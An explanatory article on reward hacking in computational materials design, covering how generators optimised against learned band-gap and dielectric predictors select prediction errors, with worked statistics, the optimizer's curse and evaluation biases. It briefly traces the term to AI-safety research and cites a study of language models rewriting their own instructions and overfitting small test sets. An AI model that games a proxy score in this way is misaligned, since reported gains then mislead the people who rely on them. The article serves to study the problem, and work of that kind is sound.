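# Reward hacking in materials design with learned property predictors

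## Designing materials with a learned property predictor

Computational materials design is the search for useful compounds by calculation, before anyone makes them in a laboratory. Much recent work pairs two machine-learned models. A generator, trained on a database of known or computed crystals, proposes new crystal structures. A property predictor, often called a surrogate, estimates a property of each proposal from its structure or composition, replacing a slow calculation or a measurement. The search then favours proposals that score well. This is fast, but the search can also raise the score by finding structures that the predictor gets wrong.

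Insulators for computer chips are a typical target. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design*, Cao and Wang (2026) rewarded a crystal generator for the product of the predicted band gap and the predicted dielectric constant. The band gap is the energy range, in electronvolts (eV), that electrons in a material cannot occupy. It is zero for a metal and wide for a good insulator. The dielectric constant measures how strongly a material polarises in an electric field, relative to a vacuum. Cao and Wang rewarded the electronic part, which comes from the electrons alone. The total also includes the response of ions that shift position.

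A chip insulator needs both a high dielectric constant and a wide band gap because it has to store charge without letting current through. Silicon dioxide, the classic choice, has a wide gap of about 8.1 eV but a dielectric constant of only about 3.8. A capacitor's silicon dioxide layer must therefore be very thin to store enough charge, and electrons then tunnel through it, as *Physics-Based Factorized Machine Learning for Predicting Ionic Dielectric Tensors* (2025) explains. Materials with a higher constant usually have a narrower gap. *Wafer-scale High-k SrTiO3 Dielectrics with Rational Barrier-layer Design for Low Leakage* (2026) finds this pattern across 21 common insulators, from silicon dioxide to barium titanate. The trade-off is strongest for the electronic part of the dielectric constant. The ionic part can reach several hundred, so some exceptional materials could combine a high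 constant with a wide gap.

The reason for multiplying the two numbers comes from the physics of leakage. Riebesell, Surta and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Pareto front of band gap and permittivity*, start from a semi-empirical formula for the current J that tunnels through the insulator under a transistor's gate:

J ∝ exp(−c · √(mΦ) · ε · t)

Here m is the effective mass of the tunnelling electron, Φ is the height of the energy barrier, ε is the total dielectric constant, c is a constant, and t is the thickness of silicon dioxide that would give the same capacitance. The exponent includes ε because a larger ε permits a physically thicker layer at the same capacitance. Computing m and Φ for thousands of materials takes too much computation, so Riebesell and colleagues follow earlier work and replace √(mΦ) with the band gap. Leakage should then fall exponentially as the product of band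 gap and dielectric constant rises. A single number that a design campaign maximises, such as this product, is called a figure of merit. Its value for silicon dioxide is about 31 eV, and the highest threshold that Riebesell and colleagues set for their candidates was 240 eV.

### The design loop

Design loops vary, and the most complete is probably MatInvent, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*. Each round starts with a batch of crystals from a diffusion model, which begins with random atom types, positions and cell dimensions and removes the noise in many small steps until a crystal remains. Cao and Wang used a generator that instead writes a crystal as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model writes text.

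A generated crystal is rarely at equilibrium, so there are usually net forces on its atoms. The next step is to relax it, which means moving the atoms and adjusting the cell until the forces are close to zero. This is done with a machine-learned interatomic potential, which predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them.

The next step is to filter candidates for stability. A compound with low energy can still decompose if a mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. To test for this, researchers plot energy against composition for all known phases. The lowest-energy phases form a convex hull (*Space Group Conditional Flow Matching*, 2025), and a compound's energy above the hull is its height over that boundary, in eV per atom. *Matbench Discovery* (2023), a benchmark for stability predictions, uses this distance instead of formation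 energy (the energy relative to the pure elements) because the distance informs the decision whether to pursue a candidate. A compound at or near zero counts as stable. Chen and colleagues keep new, non-duplicate crystals that lie less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The tolerance is deliberate, since some slightly unstable compounds exist in practice. *Matbench Discovery* cites a finding that 90% of the crystals in a large database of inorganic structures lie less than 0.067 eV per atom above the hull. The hull is only an estimate, because it contains only the phases that someone has already calculated.

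The property predictors then evaluate a random sample of the surviving candidates, and a formula combines the predictions into a score. Cao and Wang multiply the predictions. In a magnet design task with two target properties, Chen and colleagues rescale both properties and use the smaller value as the score. Unlike a minimum, a product lets an extreme value of one property make up for a poor value of the other.

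The update step trains the generator on the highest-scoring crystals, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. This is reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward. The training objective usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the fine-tuned generator moves away from the pretrained one. Chen and colleagues include it to prevent "reward overfitting". They report that for most single-property tasks, the average property value reached its target within 60 rounds and about 1,000 property evaluations.

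Some campaigns have no generator that learns from reward, but they still use a predictor to select a few candidates from very many. Riebesell and colleagues swapped chemically similar elements into 1,000 known crystals, which gave 131,685 new candidates. They discarded those that looked unstable, ranked the rest by predicted merit, and sent as many to the next stage as their computing budget allowed.

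The last step is to check some of the top-scoring candidates with density functional theory (DFT), the standard first-principles method for computing a material's energy, band gap and other properties from quantum mechanics. This check usually comes late, as it does in a recent loop called SPARC. In *Symmetry- and Property-Aware Crystal Generation with Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Materials Design*, Hsu, Bansil and Yan (2026) trained a generator to produce crystals whose dielectric constant differs between one axis and the plane perpendicular to it. Over 120 steps, a learned predictor scored 3,600 structures, and the mean reward rose from 0.17 to 0.56. They then ran DFT calculations on selected candidates, outside the loop. The rise in reward therefore shows that the predictor's scores increased, but only the DFT calculations can show how much of that increase reflects better crystals.

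### Why DFT does not score every candidate

If DFT is the standard, the obvious remedy is to use it as the reward, but it takes a lot of computing time. The work in a DFT calculation grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a cell twice as large takes about eight times as long, and relaxing a structure repeats the calculation many times. *Accelerating crystal structure prediction by machine-learning interatomic potentials with active learning* (2018) puts relaxation at more than 99.9% of the computing time in a typical DFT-based structure search. For one evaluation of energy and forces, *Training machine-learning potentials for crystal structure prediction using disordered structures* (2020) gives 0.1 to 0.5 processor-seconds per atom with DFT and 0.0001 to 0.0003 with a learned potential, roughly a thousandfold difference. Even without generators, DFT takes up a great deal of the world's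 scientific computing. In July 2022, calculations with a single DFT program were the biggest workload on ARCHER2, the largest supercomputer in the UK, according to *Learned Force Fields Are Ready For Ground State Catalyst Discovery* (2022).

Dielectric constants are harder to compute than energies because they require density functional perturbation theory, an extension of DFT that computes how electrons and ions respond to an electric field. Riebesell and colleagues estimate that screening with learned predictors takes five to six orders of magnitude less compute. Cao and Wang fine-tuned their generator for 100 to 200 steps with batches of 1,000 crystals, and they call DFT infeasible as a reward at that scale.

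Whether using DFT as the reward is infeasible depends on the property and on how many evaluations the search needs. Chen and colleagues used it to target a band gap of 3.0 eV, which took 1,600 calculations over 100 rounds. *CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) is a training environment in which every reward comes from DFT. It keeps the computation manageable by including only cubic crystals with four to eight atoms in the cell. Using a predictor in the loop is therefore a choice based on the amount of computation required, and so far it is the usual choice for dielectric constants.

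### Reward hacking and two other failures

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. In the design loop, the score is a figure of merit computed by a predictor, and it stands first of all for the same figure of merit computed by DFT. From here on, a search has hacked its reward when the predicted figure rises but the DFT figure for the same structures does not rise with it, because the search has moved towards structures that the predictor overrates. Often, part of the gain is real improvement and the rest is predictor error. The term does not imply intent, since even a procedure that simply keeps high scorers can hack its reward.

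Isolated prediction errors do not amount to reward hacking. Every predictor overrates some crystals and underrates others, which does little harm when nobody uses the predictions to select crystals. The errors become a problem when a search makes overrated crystals more common among the candidates.

A design can also fall short of the goal for reasons unrelated to the predictor. Three gaps between the score and the goal are worth distinguishing, because closing one does not narrow the other two.

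**Predictor against reference calculation.** Riebesell and colleagues used a learned band-gap predictor to keep metals out of their candidate list. When they ran DFT on 2,691 of the candidates that passed, 2,067 had a gap above 0.1 eV. The other 624 (23%) were metals or nearly so, which made them useless as insulators whatever their predicted score.

**Reference calculation against experiment.** The PBE functional, the DFT approximation behind most of the large databases, tends to underestimate band gaps, and a predictor that reproduced its training data perfectly would reproduce that bias too. DFT can also overestimate the gap of individual compounds. For CsTaTeO₆, one of two materials that Riebesell and colleagues went on to synthesise, DFT gave a gap of 2.09 eV and the measured value was 1.05 eV. The sample was black and unusable as a dielectric. Riebesell and colleagues suspect that caesium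 or tellurium evaporated and left defects, which a calculation on a perfect crystal does not include. Checking a prediction against DFT cannot catch this kind of failure, because the DFT value itself differs from the measured one.

**Figure of merit versus the designer's goal.** The top compound on Cao and Wang's final list, Cs₂LiLuF₆, has a DFT band gap of 7.37 eV and an electronic dielectric constant of 2.38. The product of the two is high, but almost entirely because of the gap, so the compound would not suit someone who wanted a strongly polarisable insulator. Cao and Wang note that their search raised the score mainly through the gap, and suggest that the dielectric predictor was trained on too few high values for the search to improve the score any other way. If so, predictor error helped steer the search towards this compound. But the compound would rank highly even with perfect predictors,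 because of a flaw in the formula, which lets a wide gap compensate for a low dielectric constant.

People sometimes use "reward hacking" for all three gaps. Cao and Wang warn of "faulty reward functions" that favour structures which then fail in experiments or in DFT, but they don't distinguish between the three. The distinction matters because a better predictor helps only with the first gap. The second calls for better calculations or for measurements, and the third calls for a different formula.

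### Where the term comes from

The term "reward hacking" entered wide use through research on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical problems and described objectives that a system can "game" with solutions that are literally valid but miss the designer's intent. Its example was a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. One of the causes it listed applies closely to property predictors. A learned reward function over many dimensions may be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values along even one of them. The paper treated an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often as a separate problem. The design loop has both problems, because DFT takes too much computation to run often and the loop uses a hackable predictor in its place.

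Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Let J₁ be the average true reward that a policy earns and J₂ its average reward under the proxy, the stand-in that training actually uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

For materials, a policy is one setting of the generator, J₁ is the mean figure of merit by DFT, and J₂ is the mean by the predictor. The pair is hackable if some change to the generator improves the predicted mean and worsens the DFT mean. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all stochastic policies, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. No realistic predictor meets that standard. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the result establishes only that a harmful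 change exists. Whether a particular search will find it is an empirical question.

Chemists encountered the problem while designing drug molecules. In 2019, Renz and colleagues devised a test for it, which Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) describe in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. Renz and colleagues trained three classifiers of similar accuracy to predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target. The second used the same training data as the first but a different random seed, and the third used different data from the same source. A generator then optimised only the first classifier's score. If that score rises while the other two lag behind, the generator may be exploiting quirks of the first classifier.

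By 2025 the borrowed term "reward hacking" had a narrower meaning in this literature, though usage still varies. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the DyRAMO method, defines it as optimisation that fails because prediction models cannot extrapolate to molecules far from their training data. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025), a perspective on drug design, applies the term to generators that inflate a molecule's docking score, an estimate of how well it binds to a protein, by attaching long, flexible chains. For crystals, *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) applies it to a generator that earned a high stability reward with structures made of a single element.

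## Why maximising a prediction selects its errors

A predictor can be right on average and still overrate most of the candidates that a search picks. This happens whenever someone chooses candidates by a number that contains error, even if the search itself has no flaw. A few simple assumptions are enough to calculate the size of the effect.

### How much of a high score is error

Write the prediction p for a candidate as its true value v plus an error e:

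p = v + e

The true value here is the one DFT would give. Suppose the true values across all candidates are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected error for a crystal picked at random is then zero.

For a crystal picked because of its high prediction, the expected error is positive. The predictions have variance s² + σ². The covariance between error and prediction is σ², because each prediction contains its own error. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. So

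E[e | p] = σ²/(s² + σ²) · (p − μ)

Error makes up a fixed share, σ²/(s² + σ²), of a candidate's predicted excess over the mean, and the rest is real. With s = 2 and σ = 1, that share is one fifth, so a candidate predicted to be 5 units above the mean is actually about 4 units above it.

The top prediction among N independent candidates is, on average, √(s² + σ²) · κ_N above the mean, where κ_N is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for 1,000. With s = 2 and σ = 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. The top prediction among 1,000 candidates is therefore about 7.2 above the mean on average, of which about 1.4 is error and 5.8 is real.

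Widening the search is still worthwhile in this case. The best of ten candidates would have a predicted excess of 3.4 and a true excess of 2.8, so searching 1,000 roughly doubles both. The prediction overstates how good the selected candidate is, but the candidate with the highest prediction is still the best choice. This is not reward hacking, because the DFT value rises along with the predicted one.

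The formula is reasonably accurate outside textbook conditions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applied a version of it to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best on a small set of test questions. The paper compared the winner's real advantage over the other rewrites with its measured advantage in nine settings. The Gaussian formula predicted the ratio of real to measured advantage with a mean absolute error of 0.064. With only 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage was real.

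A figure of merit that multiplies two predictions compounds their errors. If one predictor overestimates the band gap by 20% and another overestimates the dielectric constant by 20%, the product is 44% too high. Ranking by the product therefore favours crystals for which both predictions are too high.

### The optimizer's curse

This disappointment is usually called the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

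*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't need normal distributions. It compares the option with the highest estimate (the pick) with the option that is truly best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Estimate minus true value is therefore at least as high for the pick as for the best option. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so this difference averages zero for the best option and must average zero or more for the pick.

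The size of the optimiser's curse depends on how much the options' true values differ. If three options have the same true value and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten such options it is 1.54. In both cases the winner's apparent lead is entirely error. If the three true values instead lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. The corrected curse is larger and shrinks more slowly as the true values move apart.

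Errors that all candidates share do not affect the ranking. If a predictor overrates every oxide by the same amount, it still ranks the oxides correctly against one another. This is one reason why lower average error does not always mean better choices. *The carbon cost of materials discovery* (2025), a study of screening for solar-cell materials, compares predicting a material's maximum efficiency directly with predicting how the material absorbs light and calculating the efficiency from that. It favours the direct route, partly because that route's errors are more systematic.

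Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards the average expected beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. In the example with s = 2 and σ = 1, the correction multiplies every predicted excess over that average by 0.8, which reduces the winner's expected disappointment to zero.

A well-trained predictor may already do part of this. Training usually minimises squared error, and the ideal prediction is then the average true value of all crystals the predictor cannot distinguish. If predictions equal these averages, the crystal with the highest prediction will, on average, be as good as predicted. The simple model of independent errors therefore probably overstates the curse for crystals that resemble the training data, but training gives no such protection for unfamiliar crystals.

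### A few badly predicted materials

Real predictors are more accurate for some materials than for others. Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates have errors with σ = 6, while the other 990 still have σ = 1. The true values have the same distribution as before, so the ten are no better on average than the rest.

For those ten, the predictions have a standard deviation of √(4 + 36), or 6.32, and error makes up 90% of any predicted excess. The highest predicted excess among the ten averages about 9.7, of which about 8.8 is error, compared with 7.2 for the highest among the other 990. One of the ten ranks first overall about 74% of the time.

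| Candidates | Predicted excess of the winner | True excess of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, all with σ = 1 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| The ten with σ = 6, on their own | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000, including the ten with σ = 6 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| 100,000, including 1,000 with σ = 6 | 20.5 | 2.1 |

Replacing 1% of the well-predicted candidates with badly predicted ones raises the winner's score and cuts its true excess by more than half. In the last row, the search covers a hundred times as many candidates, with the same 1% badly predicted. The winning score doubles, but the true excess falls from 2.4 to 2.1. This is reward hacking, even though the search only sorted a longer list.

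The change would be hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy test. On a random sample, the ten bad candidates raise the mean absolute error from 0.80 to 0.84 and the root-mean-square error from 1.00 to 1.16. A test set of 100 crystals would contain one of them on average, and often none.

A designer who knew which candidates had σ = 6 could apply the Bayesian remedy to each separately. The 9.7 would shrink to 1.0, and the ten would no longer be contenders. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities needed for this remedy are supposed to come from. For materials, the designer would need a trustworthy estimate of the error for each crystal, including crystals unlike any in the training data.

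In the mixed pool, a wide enough search starts to find better materials again, although only a tenth of each further gain in score is real. The results are worse if large errors are more common than any mixture of normal distributions like this one allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that as a measure is maximised, its correlation with the goal fades only very slowly if errors are normal, but can turn negative if they follow a power law, where extreme values are much more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related limit for errors that are independent of true values and have a much heavier tail. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the candidates above it falls back to the plain average, so selecting very hard is no better than picking at random.

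Both results depend on an assumption about how error relates to true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and constructs a case in which the goal reaches its minimum as the measure reaches its maximum. The relation between error and true value can therefore matter as much as the tail of the errors. This is a limitation of the simple model, because a predictor's errors depend on the material. For example, if a band-gap predictor mistakes a metal for an insulator, the true gap is zero and the error equals the whole prediction.

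There is some evidence of the same pattern in materials screening. *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification* (2026) trained a model to predict spin Hall conductivity, which measures how strongly a material turns an electric current into a sideways flow of electron spin. It audited the model to find where it was unreliable, then used it to screen about 40,000 compositions. Only 518 had predictions above 500, in the usual units, and 15 had predictions above 1,000. Most of the shortlist came from the regime that the audit had marked as least reliable. The predictions at the top of the ranking therefore deserve the least trust, although this doesn't establish that the shortlisted materials are poor.

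### What a good test score leaves open

Researchers usually defend a property predictor by reporting its accuracy on held-out data, often as R². This is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the variance of the true values, so a perfect predictor scores 1. Ma and Zhao prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) that no R² below 1 guarantees a good choice.

In their construction, half of the candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half have a true value of 0. The predictor is exactly right about every candidate except one, which has a true value of 0 but a predicted value of 1.1. With 10,000 candidates, R² is 0.9995, yet the top-ranked candidate is the one the predictor got wrong, which has the lowest possible true value. Conversely, a predictor that triples every value has a very poor R² but ranks every candidate correctly, so it picks the best one.

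Mean squared error also doesn't show whether a predictor's error is concentrated in one large overestimate. Suppose there are 100 candidates, one with a true value of 1 and the others with 0. If one predictor is wrong by 0.2 on every candidate, maximising its prediction still selects the best one, because even in the worst case the best candidate is predicted at 0.8 and the others at 0.2. If another predictor is exactly right on 99 candidates but overestimates a single worthless one by 2, maximising its prediction selects the worthless one. Both predictors have a mean squared error of 0.04.

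Ma and Zhao also bound the damage. Suppose that every error has mean zero and a tail no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then the expected over-prediction at the selected candidate, which they call the selection tax, is at most

2σ√(ln N)

for N candidates. The argument is that the selected candidate's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool, and the largest of N such errors grows only with the square root of ln N. The bound holds even if the errors are correlated. It gives 5.3σ for 1,000 candidates and 7.4σ for a million, so screening a thousand times more candidates raises it by only about 40%. Ma and Zhao prove that the growth rate is exact, since the tax really does grow this fast when all true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal.

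The bound is reliable only if σ describes the errors of the worst-predicted candidates. In the mixed pool of 1,000, using the test-set root-mean-square error of 1.16 as σ gives a limit of 6.1, but the expected error at the winner is about 7.8. The correct σ is 6, which gives a limit of about 32, too loose to be useful. The bound also assumes that errors average zero, which is false if the predictor systematically overrates some family of materials.

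While these proofs establish what can happen, Ma and Zhao tested what happens in practice by fitting 432 surrogates to three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. The tasks were choosing settings for two standard machine-learning algorithms (1,152 and 576 options) and choosing a neural-network architecture (15,625 options). None involved materials. They trained some surrogates on representative data and others only on candidates from the worse half, which is closer to a design problem where the best materials are still unknown.

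Ma and Zhao then used each surrogate to select the candidate with the best predicted value from random pools of 100, and measured how far its true value fell short of the best in the pool. R² tracked this shortfall moderately well across the algorithm settings, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. Across the architectures, the correlation was only 0.38 with representative training data and 0.33 with training data from the worse half.

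Ma and Zhao compared R² with an audit statistic that imitates the selection by recording how often a fresh random candidate truly beats the surrogate's pick by more than a set tolerance. The audit statistic's rank correlation with the loss was 0.89 to 0.99 when they could run many true evaluations, and 0.80 to 0.94 with a more practical 120 rounds. They acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the audit statistic, because with enough evaluations it comes close to measuring the outcome directly, so the weakness of R² on the architecture task is the more informative result.

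Their experiments also include cases in which selection did no harm. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models overrated up to a third of random candidates, but as the pools grew, their top-ranked candidates were no longer overrated. This is probably because both methods predict averages of training values, so their predictions can't exceed the highest of those values. Results for linear models varied more. Two of them, fitted by the same recipe, overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, yet in pools of 1,000 the top-ranked candidate was never overrated for one model and always overrated for the other. The difference depended on whether the overrated candidates were at the top of the ranking, which the average error rate doesn't show.

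More data does not necessarily fix this. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs about optimisation from a fixed set of past evaluations. For some families of functions, a model can learn to predict well on average from a manageable number of samples, and an optimiser with access to the true function can easily find the minimum. Yet no algorithm can get close to the minimum from a manageable number of samples alone, because the samples reveal almost everything about the function except the part that determines where the minimum lies. In one such family, the functions take values between 0 and 1, and no algorithm can guarantee a result much closer than one half to the minimum.

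Qian and colleagues then prove that, for several standard algorithms, it is enough for the model to be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. This is weaker than requiring accuracy everywhere, but it is hard to check in advance because the predictor determines which points the optimiser visits.

### Sorting a list and searching a space

In the worked example, the list of candidates was fixed before the predictor ranked it, roughly as in screening campaigns such as that of Riebesell and colleagues. Choosing from a fixed list selects noise passively, because candidates whose prediction errors happen to favour them collect at the top of the ranking.

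A generator that learns from the predictor's scores changes the list of candidates by proposing more like the top scorers. If those belong to a family that the predictor overrates, the next batch contains more of that family. Badly predicted candidates, which were 1% of the list in the example, could become 10% of the batch and then most of it. Training the generator's next round on more data would make this worse if the same predictor labelled the data.

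The same thing happens to a search that moves by small steps. Since p = v + e, the slope of the prediction is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error, so both affect which way the search moves. Early on, most of the slope may come from the true value. Once the true value levels off, as it might where a wider band gap starts to lower the dielectric constant, the error determines the direction. A search can climb much further on an error that grows steadily in one direction, such as towards compositions absent from the training data, than on random noise that differs from crystal to crystal.

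*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no random noise. A single design variable runs from 0 to 1. The true value rises in a straight line to 1 at a setting of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a setting of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited, exact data, fits very well, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.06. A search for the highest prediction selects a setting of 1, where the line predicts 0.995 but the true value is 0.

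More data of the same kind would not help, because the model cannot represent the drop. A second model of the same type, trained on separate data, would have the same error in the same place, so checking against it would seem to confirm the bad choice. The example is extreme, since a real property rarely collapses within 1% of the range. Bastani and colleagues argue that the same problem can occur without such a sudden drop when a design has many variables, because a model can then be wrong in many more places without much effect on its average error.

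A study of aircraft design measured how classifiers' accuracy changes when a search chooses the designs they assess. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran optimisers that propose wing shapes and test some of them with a computationally intensive airflow simulation, which often fails to return a result. They trained standard classifiers on existing wings to predict which simulations would fail. In cross-validation on those wings, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On wings that the optimisers proposed, they scored 0.41 to 0.75, so some did worse than chance. The learned model of aerodynamic performance also often gave high scores to wings in regions of the design space where the simulation was unreliable.

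The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. If the problem is noise in the predictions for a fixed list of candidates, shrinking the predictions or averaging several independent ones will reduce it. If the search is moving into a region where the predictor is systematically wrong, averaging similar predictors changes little. The designer then has to restrict the search, for example with a KL penalty, or obtain true property values for materials in the new region.

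### Scoring a generator with its own predictor

Many papers on generative design measure a generator's success by the average predicted value for its output, using the same predictor that supplied the reward. Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023) analyse this practice for drug-like molecules in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, and their argument also applies to crystals.

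Let f* be the true property and f̂ the predictor trained on the available data. Let f∞ be the predictor that the same training method would produce from unlimited data of the same kind, and let E_G stand for an average over the generator's output. The error in the reported performance then splits into two parts:

E_G[f̂] − E_G[f*] = (E_G[f̂] − E_G[f∞]) + (E_G[f∞] − E_G[f*])

The first bracket, averaged over possible training sets, is what Kajino and colleagues call the reuse-and-finiteness bias. A predictor trained on a finite dataset has accidental errors, which the generator learns to exploit. When the same predictor evaluates the generator, those errors count as success. If the predictor is unbiased and the generator fully maximises the predicted score, this bias is either zero or optimistic. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset.

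The second bracket is the misspecification bias, which remains even with unlimited data. Training makes f∞ as accurate as possible on molecules like those in the dataset, but the bias depends on how accurate f∞ is on the molecules that the generator makes. The bias tends to grow as these molecules get further from the dataset.

One safeguard is to split the data, train one predictor to supply the reward, and train another on the held-out part to grade the result. This works less well than testing an ordinary predictor on held-out data, because nobody has true values for the newly generated molecules. The held-out data therefore cannot check the predictions directly and can only train another imperfect predictor. Kajino and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of the reuse-and-finiteness bias has an error that shrinks no faster than the bias itself. A bootstrap, which repeats the whole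 procedure on resampled versions of the dataset, does better. Neither method removes the misspecification bias, because both predictors can share the same mistakes. Renz and colleagues' control classifiers likewise cannot reveal errors that all three models have in common.

To measure the two biases, Kajino and colleagues needed to know each molecule's true property, so they took an existing predictor of how strongly molecules act on the CCR5 receptor and treated its output as the truth. They then trained new predictors on samples of 64 to 8,192 molecules and trained generators to maximise the new predictions. With 128 molecules, the misspecification bias was about twice the reuse-and-finiteness bias, and neither was negligible. The generators' true performance barely changed with sample size, which suggests that they were not adapting much to particular samples. The reuse-and-finiteness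 bias in this experiment therefore came mainly from the predictors having too little data.

The generators' reported scores were too high, but their true score of about 6.8 was still better than the 5.8 from random choice. When Kajino and colleagues pushed the generators to imitate the molecules in the dataset, the misspecification bias fell, but so did true performance.

They use the analysis to explain a familiar problem with a chemistry benchmark in which the task is to maximise logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in an oily solvent rather than in water. The standard software estimates logP with a linear model fitted to experimental values, rather than deriving it from physics, so the benchmark's supposed true values are themselves predictions. Generators that maximised this estimate often produced unrealistic molecules far from any in the data, and the benchmark gave them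 high scores.

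## Where band-gap and dielectric predictors go wrong

A few bad predictions can mislead a search, so it matters which materials a predictor gets badly wrong. For band gaps and dielectric constants, that depends mostly on the training data and partly on how the predictor represents a crystal.

### From a crystal to a number

Most of these predictors are graph neural networks, which take in a crystal as a graph where each atom is a node and edges join nearby atoms. Lou and Ganose (2024) describe a typical dielectric predictor, AnisoNet, in *Discovery of highly anisotropic dielectric crystals with equivariant graph neural networks*. AnisoNet joins atoms up to 5 ångströms (Å) apart, roughly two bond lengths. Each node starts as a list of numbers that identifies the element. The network then updates each list several times, using the neighbours' lists and the distances and directions to them,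 so that the list describes the atom's surroundings as well as the atom itself. Finally, the network averages over all the atoms to produce its output.

A band gap is a single number, but a dielectric constant can differ between directions, so AnisoNet predicts a symmetric 3 × 3 tensor with six independent entries. The three diagonal entries give the response along the three axes. By construction, the predicted tensor rotates with the crystal, and a cubic crystal always gets the same response in every direction. This prevents errors that break the crystal's symmetry, but the predicted values can still be wrong. *Dual-Level Atomic and Coordination Geometry Learning for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) describes MEGNet, the band-gap predictor that Cao and Wang used, as an earlier graph network that can also take in conditions such as temperature and pressure.

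Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error between its output and values from DFT, known as labels. Lou and Ganose trained on a random 80% of their materials, used 10% to decide when to stop, and kept 10% for testing. Because training minimises an average, a rare kind of material has little influence on the trained network unless its errors are very large.

### Training data and test errors

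For SPARC's dielectric task, Hsu and colleagues trained the band-gap predictor on 121,065 materials and the dielectric predictor on only 5,363. Both sets come from the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties. It holds more than 150,000 structures but only about 7,000 dielectric tensors (Hua, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Dielectric Tensor Predictions for Inorganic Materials using Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*). A single dielectric calculation can take hundreds of processor-hours.

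Data on other properties does little to make up for this shortage. Hua and colleagues first trained their dielectric predictors on the formation energies of 133,000 crystals, but this reduced the average error of their best version only from 1.41 to 1.35.

On held-out materials, SPARC's band-gap predictor has an average error of 0.252 eV, and its dielectric predictor has an average error of 0.083 to 0.088 for each diagonal entry. Cao and Wang report errors of 0.314 eV for MEGNet and 0.297 for AnisoNet, the predictors in their design loop. Lou and Ganose, who developed AnisoNet, report an error of 0.311, or 6.6% of the average value in the test set.

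The test sets behind these dielectric figures, which look surprisingly good for so little data, leave out the hardest cases. Lou and Ganose removed every material with an electronic dielectric constant above 15, because the few examples in that range, some as high as 80, distorted the training. That left 6,706 materials. SPARC's dielectric dataset has the same number of materials from the same database, so it is probably the same filtered set.

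Errors are larger on datasets that keep higher values. Hua and colleagues report an average error of 1.41 on a dataset with tensor entries up to 99, and about 3.2 on one with entries up to 1,000. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough. The second figure also varied by about 0.7 between random splits of the data, presumably depending on which extreme materials ended up in the test set. The second dataset comes from the JARVIS-DFT database. *Explore State-of-the-Art Materials Design Methods*, a public leaderboard from NIST, lists average errors of 0.12 eV for the band gaps in that database, and 17.8 and 25.6 for two measures of dielectric response.

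Band-gap errors also need to be compared with the size of the gaps. *Towards a universal model for spin-orbit coupled Wannier Hamiltonians* (2026) reports an average error of 0.08 eV on a test set with a mean gap of 0.47 eV, so the error is about 17% of the mean.

A predictor can also have a low average error but make a few very large errors. On a benchmark of measured band gaps from Matbench, a set of standard tests for materials models, the best listed model has an average error of 0.29 eV and a worst error of 7.6 eV. Its root-mean-square error is 2.5 times its average error, whereas normally distributed errors would give a ratio of 1.25. Very large errors are therefore much more common than they would be under a normal distribution, and strong selection on predicted values is most likely to backfire when errors are distributed this way.

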